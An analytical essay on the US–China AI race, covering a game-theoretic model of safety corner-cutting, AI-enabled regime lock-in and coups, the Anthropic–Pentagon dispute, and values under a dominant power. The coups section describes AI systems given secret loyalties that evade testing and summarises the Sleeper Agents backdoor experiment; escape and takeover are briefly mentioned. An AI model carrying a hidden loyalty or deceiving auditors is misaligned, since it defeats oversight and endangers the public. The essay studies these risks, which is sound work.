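The risk depends on more than how careful the leading country is, because even careful developers may cut corners when a rival is close. Another commenter in the online discussion pointed out that hardly anyone gets to choose between American and Chinese AGI. The usual choice is whether China will be 6 to 12 months behind the United States or only 3 to 6. So it matters a great deal whether a larger lead makes the leader safer.

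*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to build the first AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

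A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, its enmity, is how much worse it considers a rival's safe success than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows how strong the other is. The follower can let the leader win, or cut its own precautions until it overtakes. To overtake, it has to set its safety just below the leader's safety minus the lead. Its two options are then worth:

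```
letting the leader win = s × (1 − e)
overtaking the leader  = s − lead
```

Overtaking is the better option if *s* − lead is greater than *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* × *e* being greater than the lead. The leader therefore cannot be safer than its lead divided by the follower's enmity, or the follower will undercut it. It has no reason to be less safe than that either, since it is already winning. The result is the rule that Armstrong and colleagues give:

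```
leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and (lead ÷ enmity)
```

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent. At that level the follower gets 0.3 either way. If the leader tried to be safer, say at 0.7, the follower would get 0.42 by letting it win and almost 0.5 by overtaking, so it would overtake. The percentages in this table follow from the same rule:

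| Lead | Disaster at enmity 1 | Disaster at enmity 0.4 | Disaster at enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The model leaves out a great deal, and its results are not forecasts. It assumes that there is only one winner, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that complete safety is always possible at some sacrifice. It also assumes that both teams understand the danger correctly, although in practice the more optimistic one would cut more corners. Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but such attitudes may exist. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* that the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could return, with officials accepting a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

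The model also measures a lead relative to what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions, not in months. A lead of 1 equals that whole gain. In June David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). If dropping all precautions would save a year, that is a lead of 0.5 to 0.75, and even at an enmity of 1 the chance of disaster would be between 25 and 50 per cent. If it would save three years, the same lead would be only 0.17 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster would be 75 to 83 per cent. Nobody knows how long it would take to make a superintelligence safe, so nobody can say whether today's lead is large or small by the model's measure.

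The formula is the same whichever country leads. The paper gives both teams the same enmity, but only the follower's affects the calculation above. If China led, the safety of its AI would depend on how much Americans hated the idea of a safe Chinese victory. The more firmly Washington believes that Chinese dominance would be as bad as extinction, the more dangerous a Chinese lead becomes, however careful the Chinese are. An American lead is dangerous in the same way if Beijing expects the United States to use its victory to overthrow the Party.

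Knowing who is ahead also adds to the risk, because a team that knows a rival is just behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. If enmity is 1, and the two teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent when neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. It rises to about 67 per cent when each knows both capabilities. Governments and companies now publish comparisons of American and Chinese AI systems every few weeks, which in this model raises the risk. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

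### Whether a large lead buys safety

Anthropic argues in its May 2026 paper that a close race discourages caution, because American and Chinese companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic says a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules and norms for AI. In 2024, Aschenbrenner made the more specific claim that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead by putting extra work into alignment during an intelligence explosion.

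Jeffrey Ding is not convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer. In ChinAI he quotes a passage from *Racing to the Precipice*, which found that adding teams can sometimes reduce the danger. The passage does not fit his argument very well, because it concerns the number of teams rather than the size of the lead. It describes a race in which each team knows only its own capability, and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. Adding teams then makes it more likely that the winner is a strong one, with less need to cut corners. The paper supports Anthropic's view that a larger lead is safer, at least when each side knows the other's strength.

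Ding's stronger objection is that the United States would get its larger lead through tighter chip controls, which make Chinese cooperation on safety less likely. In the model, this could cancel the benefit of the larger lead. If the controls doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubled China's enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety would stay at 0.5. If enmity rose to 1, safety would fall to 0.4. Anthropic expects the opposite, that China will cooperate more readily with a country that is far ahead. Both effects are possible, and neither side has much evidence on which is larger. Washington and Beijing began talking about AI safety in 2026 while the controls were in force, so controls do not rule out cooperation.

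Another weakness in the argument is that companies, not countries, have built AI systems so far, and a two-year American lead over China would not give any American company a two-year lead over its American competitors. Suppose two of these companies are 0.02 apart in the model and have an enmity of only 0.1, because neither would mind very much if the other won. The leader's safety is 0.2, as low as it would be between bitter enemies who are 0.2 apart. A national lead allows more time for safety only if someone can make all the companies in the leading country use it that way.

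The US government seems unlikely to do this. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. The administration cites foreign competition as a reason not to regulate, even though the United States is ahead. When Amodei and other heads of American AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump played the idea down and said that reining in AI took only a smart president. If officials treat every lead as too small to risk, a larger lead will not make them more careful.

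Modest precautions would shorten the American lead very little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the main American proposals for testing, disclosure and whistleblower protection would add about 1 per cent to the cost of training a model. Outside audits and chips that report their location might add another 1 per cent. The essay assumes that the United States has ten times China's computing power, so these costs would reduce the advantage to about 9.8 times. It also assumes that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, so the lead would shrink by three to six days. Some of the rules might also protect the lead, because securing a data centre against an AI system's escape makes it harder for Chinese spies to break in.

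That is a good answer to anyone who says safety rules would slow the United States too much, but it does not show that such rules would be enough. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour takes much less work than finding out how to remove it, which might take months or years while the company badly wants to use the system. Only a large lead would allow a delay that long, and somebody would have to decide to use the lead that way.

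A dominant China might find it easier to enforce a halt to AI development. The US government would probably need new laws or the agreement of several rival companies, while the Chinese government could order all its laboratories to stop on the same day. The Party has used such powers before, when it abruptly halted the stock-market launch of the payments company Ant Group in 2020. But China's leaders would have to believe that the danger was real and hear about it in time, and their subordinates would have good reasons to keep quiet.

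## How AI could make a dominant government permanent

The power to stop every laboratory on the same day would also help a government that wanted to stay in power forever. No government has lasted forever, because rulers die and depend on people who may turn against them. Some writers think AI could remove both weaknesses and so make a regime permanent.

### What has ended autocracies so far

Dictators mostly lose power to people who work for them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders, such as ministers and army officers, removed 205 of them. Popular uprisings removed 32, and foreign intervention removed 16. Many of the insiders became the next dictator, so the count is better evidence about how rulers fall than about how regimes fall.

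Crowds usually win only if soldiers hold back. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize control of the Soviet government, but their troops never stormed the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In Beijing in May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army against protesters. The Party imprisoned him and found other commanders, who cleared Tiananmen Square in early June. A ruler who gives such an order has to guess how many soldiers will refuse it.

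Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. Dictators also need workers, as Poland's Communists found when strikers occupied the shipyards in 1980. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from this dependence. A government with enough capable machines would need far fewer soldiers, civil servants and workers.

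| What has ended autocracies | How AI might prevent it | What could still go wrong for the rulers |
|---|---|---|
| The next leader reforms | AI advisers and officials keep to the founder's aims | Heirs fight over who commands the AI |
| Soldiers and officials defect | Weapons and offices run without them | The engineers defect, or the AI has a hidden loyalty |
| The public revolts | Surveillance finds organisers before they act | Protests start without organisers |
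| Rivals invade, or set a better example | Dominance leaves no rival strong enough to matter | Nuclear-armed rivals survive |

Surveillance alone has not saved regimes in the past. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, roughly one for every 180 people. The country's rulers still fell, because Moscow would no longer send troops to save them and their own officials were unwilling to shoot the crowds in Leipzig. An AI system could go much further than the Stasi by reading every message in the country, but better information about the crowds would not have brought Soviet troops or made the officials willing to shoot.

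### Caplan's argument about succession and rivals

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan explained how a totalitarian government might last. Totalitarian governments try to remake their citizens through an all-embracing ideology, police terror and control of the media, the army and the economy. Caplan classes China since Deng Xiaoping as authoritarian, a milder kind of dictatorship that has historically lasted longer.

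Caplan's first premise is that misery does not bring down totalitarian governments. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and lost power only because foreign armies defeated him. The evidence is thin, and Caplan counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. Poor economic performance may also weaken such governments indirectly, since Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms were partly an attempt to revive a stagnant economy.

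Succession may be the weak point of such a regime, if misery is not. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng largely abandoned Mao's economic policies, and Gorbachev lost control of his reforms. Caplan thinks the Soviet leadership could have avoided collapse by considering only hardliners for the top job. That assumes they could tell who was a hardliner, which may be difficult, since Khrushchev had served Stalin loyally for decades. But North Korea's rulers have twice passed power from father to son without much reform, so a careful regime can survive a succession.

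The next step in the argument is that successors go soft because senior officials see the outside world, notice that people in freer countries are richer and happier, and lose faith in their own system. A regime can prevent this by cutting itself off, but then it stops learning from foreigners and falls behind, perhaps so far that other countries can overthrow it at little risk. AI might ease this dilemma, because a country whose machines did most of its research would have less need of foreign ideas. China's rulers have already found another way to avoid it. Caplan notes that authoritarian governments can often give their people a decent standard of living, so contact with other countries does them little harm.

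Caplan concluded that totalitarian rule would be much more stable if no free countries were left. Its leaders could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone, and their successors would never see a better system. He put the chance of a world totalitarian government arising within 1,000 years and lasting at least another 1,000 at 5 per cent. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if it fell to one. He admits that these are guesses, but nearly all his worry depends on whether rival countries survive.

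Nick Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a country might use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate its rivals. Caplan replied that, with modern communications, the first country to make the breakthrough was very unlikely to keep its monopoly for long enough. The present gap of about half a year between American and Chinese models supports him so far, though a self-reinforcing lead would not. He worried more that exaggerated fear of some other catastrophe would persuade people to accept a world government, which might later turn totalitarian. Plans for one country or agency to enforce AI safety everywhere carry that risk too.

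Caplan also expected surveillance to help little. The later Soviet Union kept its people in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year, and cameras cannot identify a Politburo member who secretly doubts the system. He thought brain scans, genetic screening or life extension might eventually solve that problem. He did not discuss giving senior posts to AI systems, which would leave a ruler with fewer human officials who might secretly disagree. The ruler would need assurance that the systems would obey, which developers cannot yet provide.

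### Whether machines could keep a regime's aims unchanged

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, goes much further than Caplan. It argues that AGI would make it feasible for an institution to pursue fixed aims for millions, and possibly trillions, of years. It claims only that this would be possible, not that it will happen.

They first argue that people forget or reinterpret what a founder wanted, whereas a computer can store a very detailed description of the founder's aims, or an AI system that holds them, and copy it exactly. Suppose an institution keeps five copies, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted before the next inspection, and inspectors restore whatever version most copies agree on. This could fail only if three or more copies were corrupted, which has about a 1 in 100,000 chance. More copies would make that chance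 smaller still.

This works only if the copies fail independently. Five systems with the same training may share the same flaw, and then they will agree on the wrong answer. Storing the aims perfectly also does not settle what they mean in a situation nobody foresaw. Judges have argued about the meaning of the American constitution for more than two centuries, even though its text is well preserved.

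The next premise is that AI systems could apply the institution's aims competently and loyally. They would not die, and whoever ran the institution could check later versions for drift against a stored original. Suppose each change of leader carries a 10 per cent chance of bringing in a reformer. The chance of getting through *n* changes without one is 0.9^*n*, which is 35 per cent for 10 changes and about 0.5 per cent for 50. If AI cut the risk at each change to 0.1 per cent, the regime would have a 95 per cent chance of getting through 50. To last for centuries, a regime has to keep reformers out almost without fail, which no human dynasty or party has done.

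The argument depends on alignment working very well. A government that built its rule on badly aligned AI might lose power to the AI. That loss could be just as permanent, but the government would not have locked in its own rule. Success at alignment therefore makes a permanent dictatorship more feasible while making an AI takeover less likely.

The last premise of Finnveden and his co-authors is that no rival can later destroy the institution, because most of the world's economic and military power supports it when it begins. They do not assume that the institution is a tyranny, and people could use the same methods to entrench a democratic constitution. The objection is that power may never become that concentrated. The founders would also have to agree on what to make permanent while AI was changing their circumstances quickly and they had good reason to keep their options open.

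### Facial recognition and protest in China

Much of this is speculation about machines that do not exist, but economists have measured what an earlier kind of AI did for the Chinese government. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined data on Chinese AI companies with records of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. After unrest in an area, officials there bought more facial-recognition AI, and the purchases reduced later unrest.

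Officials who expect trouble may hire more police as well as buy cameras, so a simple comparison could confuse the effects of the two. The four economists therefore used the weather, which affects how readily people go out to protest. Weather that would normally bring out protesters had less effect where officials had already bought facial recognition.

Beraja and colleagues found that companies with government contracts also went on to innovate more, for commercial customers as well as for the state, and became more likely to export. Companies without contracts suffered no detectable harm. MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges* describes a cycle in which the technology quells dissent and also strengthens the country's capacity to innovate. In this industry, at least, spending on repression funded research, which is hard to reconcile with Caplan's argument that control leads to stagnation.

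The study is a limited guide to whether AI could make a government permanent. Its data on unrest come from news reports, and censors may have kept some protests out of the news. The data also end before governments had language models that could read and summarise everybody's conversations. Local protests were probably never the main threat to the Party. In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns despite the cameras, and the government abandoned the policy within weeks. Police later traced some of the protesters, which may make people more reluctant to protest next time.

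The same economists studied sales abroad in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023). Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import facial recognition from China, especially in years of unrest, and their political institutions tended to deteriorate around the same time. The economists did not find this pattern in AI imports from the United States.

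Jeffrey Ding doubts that exported technology spreads authoritarian rule, and these data cannot show whether he is right. A frightened government may buy cameras and arrest journalists in the same year without the cameras causing the arrests. It could also buy cameras elsewhere if China refused to sell them. The exports probably help some rulers do what they already wanted to do. That would still matter if China were dominant, because rulers who depended on Chinese systems to stay in office would find it hard to defy Beijing.

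### How a small group could take over a democracy

The United States has no party with a permanent claim to rule, so a permanent American regime would first have to overcome the constitution. *AI-enabled coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that this could happen even in an established democracy. It names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects as most likely to attempt it. The danger comes from AI that surpasses the best human experts in skills useful for seizing power, such as strategic planning, weapons development and cyberattacks.

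The report gives three reasons why such AI would make coups easier. A president or chief executive could order an AI workforce to be loyal to him personally, and it would have no conscience or oath to the constitution that might make it refuse. Someone who helps develop the AI could give it a secret loyalty that testers fail to notice. And a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest systems, so nobody else could use comparable AI to see what they were doing or stop them.

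In Wiblin's podcast *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (2025), Davidson describes three ways to use these advantages. Plotters could turn an existing army's AI systems against the government, a private group could build its own armed force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances from inside, perhaps without ever doing anything that looked like a coup.

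Soldiers' reluctance helped end martial law in South Korea in 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared it on the night of 3 December and sent soldiers to parliament. Many of them were slow to act and avoided using force, so enough members got inside to vote the decree down within hours. Yoon later lost office. Armed robots under his sole command might have kept the members out.

Nobody has attempted an AI-enabled coup, and *Here Are The Pathways* calls the threat convincing but notes that little empirical work exists. Some evidence suggests that a model's hidden loyalty could survive testing. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A secret loyalty to a person would be more complicated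 to hide, and auditors would be looking for it, so the experiment shows only that the idea is not far-fetched.

China's rulers have reason to fear the same plots. Xi has repeatedly purged his generals, and in October 2025 the Party expelled He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that runs the armed forces. A leader who trusts his commanders so little would find obedient machines attractive, but he would have to trust the engineers who trained them.

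### The dispute between Anthropic and the US government

In 2026 the American company Anthropic refused to let its government use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, two of the uses of AI that matter most for lock-in. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The Pentagon demanded "all lawful use" without these restrictions.

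When Anthropic would not agree, President Trump and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that they would remove it from the government's supply chain. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports that no US company had ever publicly received this label under one of the two laws involved, and that the government normally uses the label against suppliers that might let an enemy into military systems.

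Anthropic said that AI was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated people's rights. The Pentagon said private companies should not be able to constrain military action, and government lawyers warned that the restrictions could disable military systems during operations. The Pentagon's argument is stronger if one takes Forethought's list of likely plotters seriously, because a company that decides what an army's AI will do has some power over the army. But "all lawful use" is a weak limit if the people giving the orders also decide what is lawful. An AI system that accepted their judgment would carry out the kind of order that made General Xu hesitate.

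The courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, and wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Hegseth had proposed compelling the company to supply its technology days before he called it a security risk. Lin thought this showed that the government regarded Anthropic as essential to national security.

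On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a broader law, by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the law concerns a supplier's actions, not its motives. It also found that the ban resulted from the contract dispute and not from Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now give the same label to any contractor that enforced restrictions the government disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith.

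Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, partly because it has reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the executive. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the Trump administration urged the court to refuse. The court had apparently not decided by early December.

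Anthropic, an American company, was able to refuse its own defence department, criticise it in public and beat it in one court. The appeals judges noted that the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the ban. A Chinese company that sued the army over surveillance would be unlikely to prosper afterwards.

However, the refusal did little to prevent automated repression. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to Fortune's *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal* (2026). Other suppliers also have more reason to comply. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that the government may be able to use the broad ruling against other domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with what it wants. Neither court decided whether the government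 may use AI for mass surveillance or let weapons choose targets on their own. Congress could settle those questions by law, which would limit the government much more firmly than one company's contract terms.

### Whether elections, courts and a free press would be enough

Some people argue that it hardly matters which country leads, because anyone with AI this powerful would use it to stay in power. They are partly right, because constitutional limits depend on people who refuse orders, and AI could replace those people in any country.

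After the 2020 election, for example, Trump pressed officials to overturn his defeat. Georgia's secretary of state refused to "find" him the votes he needed, Vice-President Mike Pence refused to reject the results from disputed states, and judges, some of whom Trump had appointed, dismissed his lawsuits. He left office on schedule. AI systems loyal to the president could have done some of these jobs the way he wanted.

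China's leader faces much weaker resistance. In March 2018 China's parliament voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the president's two-term limit, which allowed Xi to stay on. Chinese courts answer to the Party, and there are no national elections that could remove it from power. Party colleagues could still remove a leader, as they have in other countries, but the Party would remain in charge.

American courts and pressure groups can also uncover plans before they go far. In September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel on future military technology whose leaders include Elon Musk and the weapons maker Palmer Luckey. Three watchdog groups sued, saying the panel broke rules on open meetings and balanced membership. On 23 November a judge called its work "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon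 Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The panel may be harmless, but the lawsuit gives Americans a way to find out.

But these checks are slow. The Anthropic case has gone nine months without a final answer, and the lawsuit over Project Meridian is unresolved. If AI progress speeds up as much as some researchers expect, a president or a company could gain decisive capabilities weeks before the first hearing.

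Until someone has an obedient AI army and civil service, the United States is much better protected than China against permanent rule. An American who wanted to rule permanently would have to break the law in front of voters, judges, reporters and soldiers who could still stop him, while the CCP would only have to keep the power it already has. Once a small group in either country controlled AI soldiers and officials and nobody else did, this difference would mostly disappear. American institutions therefore help only if people use them before then, for instance to require independent audits of AI systems for secret loyalties, keep the strongest systems out of the hands of a few people, and forbid military AI to obey illegal orders.

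### What military dominance adds

A regime could become permanent at home without dominating the world. If nuclear weapons deter invasion and AI prevents succession crises, defection and revolt, the CCP could rule China indefinitely even if the United States remained just as strong. North Korea's government has survived for more than 75 years with hardly any influence abroad.

A government that was merely rich would still face rivals it could not defeat. They could shelter its exiles, broadcast to its citizens, recruit its scientists and restrict its supplies. It would also have to keep up with them in technology, which would require giving talented people some freedom and the chance to see how others live. Over several generations, this pressure might bring down a government that could survive any single protest, as it did in the Soviet Union.

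Military dominance would remove much of the pressure from other countries. The dominant country could forbid others to build advanced AI, demand that they hand over exiles, and overthrow any government that helped its opponents. It could also stagnate without being overtaken, because it could hold other countries back. Rulers this secure might still choose to relax their repression, but nobody outside the country could force them to.

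A dominant power might leave some free countries alone, and its officials could then still compare their lives with those of foreigners. If James Fearon is right that superintelligence could not reliably disarm a nuclear state, several rivals would probably survive whatever the dominant power wanted. They could not free its subjects by force, because its own nuclear weapons and AI would protect it, but they could keep its system from spreading to the whole world. Caplan thinks that would lower the risk from 25 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

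## Whose values and interests a dominant power's AI would serve

People would have less reason to fear a permanent government if it treated them well. If developers learn to align AI reliably, other people's lives will depend on what the owners of the leading country's systems want and on whether anyone else can influence those owners.

The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that even the more sophisticated kinds of alignment may not protect people from a fanatical ruler. An AI might carry out its owner's present wishes, or it might do what the owner would want after learning more and thinking longer. The second may not be safer, because a fanatic may wish to become more devout rather than better informed. If developers instead trained the AI to follow written principles, its behavior would depend heavily on who wrote them.

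### How people might live under a dominant CCP

One utilitarian argument, which values democracy and rights only for their effect on welfare, supports a fairly optimistic view of ordinary life in a CCP-led future and a pessimistic view of the long run. Beijing has treated Uyghurs and Tibetans brutally, but according to the argument, such groups will make up a tiny share of the total if the future contains trillions of people and nearly all of them are culturally Han Chinese. This is not very comforting, since forced assimilation would be one reason they were so few. A government with that record might also find new groups to persecute.

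The next step in the argument is that governments police speech largely because they fear losing power. If everybody knew that the CCP could not be overthrown, and small drones could stop a violent rebel on the spot, its leaders might let people say what they liked. They might also run the economy better than earlier communists did. Earlier central planners lacked the information that markets gather through prices, but a superintelligence might supply enough of it to prevent another Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign, during which tens of millions starved. On this argument, average welfare would probably be fairly high, perhaps higher than most critics of the CCP assume.

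It still concludes that most of the possible value would be lost. Over the past few centuries people have come to care more about peasants, women, ethnic minorities, animals and future generations, and it argues that most of these changes began in the West. The best future may need more such changes, for example in how people treat AI systems, if these turn out to be capable of suffering. If there are moral truths to discover, they would probably seem strange to followers of any present ideology, including Xi Jinping Thought. Even if there are none, a society in which many views compete should produce results that more people can accept. A civilisation that spread through space under one party's values might be pleasant enough and still fall far short of what was possible.

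How much this matters depends on how one values the distant future. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today and their grandchildren may find a comfortable but unfree China tolerable, while someone who counts trillions of future lives will see the lost moral progress as by far the worst consequence.

The hope that a secure ruler would relax control has a poor historical record. Stalin carried out the Great Terror in 1937 and 1938, after he had defeated his rivals. Xi tightened control over lawyers, churches and the press after 2012, when China was richer and stronger than it had been for centuries. The best-known relaxations, under Khrushchev and Deng, followed the death of a tyrant, which life extension might postpone. Free speech is also worth less to people if nothing they say can change how they live.

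Taiwan is good evidence that the problem is the political system and not Chinese culture. It shares much of the mainland's heritage and was a dictatorship under martial law until 1987, but it has elected its presidents directly since 1996 and legalised same-sex marriage in 2019. So a Chinese one-party state can become a liberal democracy within a generation, unless someone has first made its rule permanent.

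The argument for trusting the West also has problems. Western countries ran the Atlantic slave trade and still keep billions of animals in factory farms. Their pluralism may not survive advanced AI. If the most efficient economy consists of countless copies of one AI system, or of systems that share its aims, little real disagreement may remain, wherever the system was built. Western subcultures might also break away with their own AI and live by whatever rules they chose, some of them cruel. The case for an American lead is therefore strongest if many people in the United States can still disagree, and act on their disagreements, after superintelligence arrives.

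### A survey about eternal punishment

Advanced AI could also let rulers act on cruel wishes that nobody can carry out today. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, designed to measure how common one such wish is. One question was whether people should create hell, if it did not exist, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Two similar questions were about a system that would make deserving people feel unbearable pain forever.

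The researchers counted people only if their answers were consistent, which meant agreeing with the statement, choosing "Forever" from 11 possible durations for the punishment, and saying that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it. On the question about hell, 11 to 14 per cent qualified in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 per cent in China, Turkey and Saudi Arabia. Across the questions, about 16 to 19 per cent of Chinese respondents and 10 to 14 per cent of Americans qualified. Most of the Chinese sample was atheist or agnostic, so belief in hell does not explain the difference.

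These figures come from 1,084 of the 3,082 people surveyed. The researchers excluded those who failed attention checks, admitted answering dishonestly, gave an impossible year of birth or gave percentages that did not add up. Filtering changed some results a lot. In the raw data, a quarter of Chinese respondents seemed to believe that at least 58 per cent of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. After filtering, the 58 per cent figure fell to 10 per cent. Many Chinese participants had evidently answered carelessly, and some of them may have got through the filter.

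The researchers reply that their main results hold up even without the attention checks, and that random clicking would seldom produce a consistent set of answers. A random clicker would qualify about 4 per cent of the time, given a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing, a 1 in 11 chance of choosing "Forever" and a near certainty of saying at least 1 per cent. But someone who always picked the highest answer would qualify every time. The samples are also small. If the six countries kept equal numbers, each had about 180 people, and a result of 17 per cent would have a margin of error of more than 5 points either way. Translation may have changed the meaning of the questions, and online panels do not represent a whole country.

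So the survey is weak evidence that Chinese people are more punitive than Americans, and somewhat better evidence that a minority in both countries say they want something monstrous. People answering an abstract question may not mean what they say. Ordinary people would not control a superintelligence anyway, and neither government has shown any interest in eternal punishment.

Governments' past actions are more informative. By the essay's count, totalitarian regimes caused 60 per cent of deaths from mass violence since 1800, authoritarian ones 30 per cent and democracies less than 3 per cent. The count leaves out accidental famines, and the researchers call many of their classifications uncertain, but a few changes would not close so large a gap. Mao's China was totalitarian, while today's China is closer to authoritarian by Caplan's definitions.

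### Sharing the wealth at home

Some people expect China to share the wealth from AI more fairly than the United States would. A commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* argued that American productivity gains have gone mostly to the very rich for 50 years, while the CCP keeps its capitalists under control. On this view, an American superintelligence would leave most people living on a basic income at best, with no economic power.

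The CCP does have power over its billionaires. In 2021 Xi began a "common prosperity" campaign to reduce inequality, and within weeks Alibaba and Tencent, two technology companies, each promised about 100 billion yuan (roughly $15 billion) for it. But taking money from companies doesn't mean giving it to households. Xi warned the same year against "welfarism", by which he meant generous benefits that make people lazy. Pensions for elderly villagers average little more than 200 yuan (about $30) a month. In economic slumps, as another commenter pointed out, Beijing has preferred to subsidise strategic industries rather than help people buy more. Although China is a socialist country, official figures put its income inequality close to the American level, which is high for a rich country.

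Xi's attitude may partly reflect a fear that China cannot afford a welfare state. AI could make the country rich enough to afford one, but it would not necessarily change his belief that hardship builds character, which he has also expressed by telling young people to "eat bitterness".

The best argument for the United States is that voters can change its policy. If AI put tens of millions of Americans out of work, candidates who promised them money would have a good chance of winning. American policy can change quickly, but elections don't guarantee that a change will last. Congress expanded payments to parents in 2021, and child poverty fell to 5.2 per cent, the lowest rate on record. Congress then let the expansion lapse, and the rate more than doubled the next year.

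The heads of some American AI companies also say they want everyone to benefit, and they may be sincere, but their statements are not binding. Sam Altman of OpenAI has long supported a basic income, and Dario Amodei has described in detail how AI might cure diseases and help poor countries develop.

Oil states give some idea of what happens when a government no longer depends on its people's work. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it saved the money for the whole population. Equatorial Guinea was already a dictatorship, and its oil mostly enriched the president's family and associates. Kuwait's ruling family has never faced an election that could remove it, but it gives Kuwaitis jobs, housing and free health care. A dominant CCP could be as generous as Kuwait's rulers if its leaders chose. Unlike people under either government, Norwegians can vote out leaders who stop sharing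 the money, at least while elections still decide who controls it.

### What foreigners could expect

Kuwait is less generous to foreigners, who make up most of its population and do much of its hardest work. Most of the world's people would be in a similar position under a dominant China or United States. The person who opened the online discussion, a citizen of neither country, asked what life would be like for a non-citizen in each system.

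A leader has good moral reasons to share with foreigners. Developers trained their models on writing from all over the world, and everyone bears the risk of an accident, whether or not they agreed to it. But neither country's law requires sharing, and many people believe that a government should put its own citizens first. One American commenter said that "America First" is at least controversial among American intellectuals, whereas people the commenter had met in China were puzzled that any other policy existed. That impression comes from a few conversations, but the CCP does not claim to govern on behalf of foreigners.

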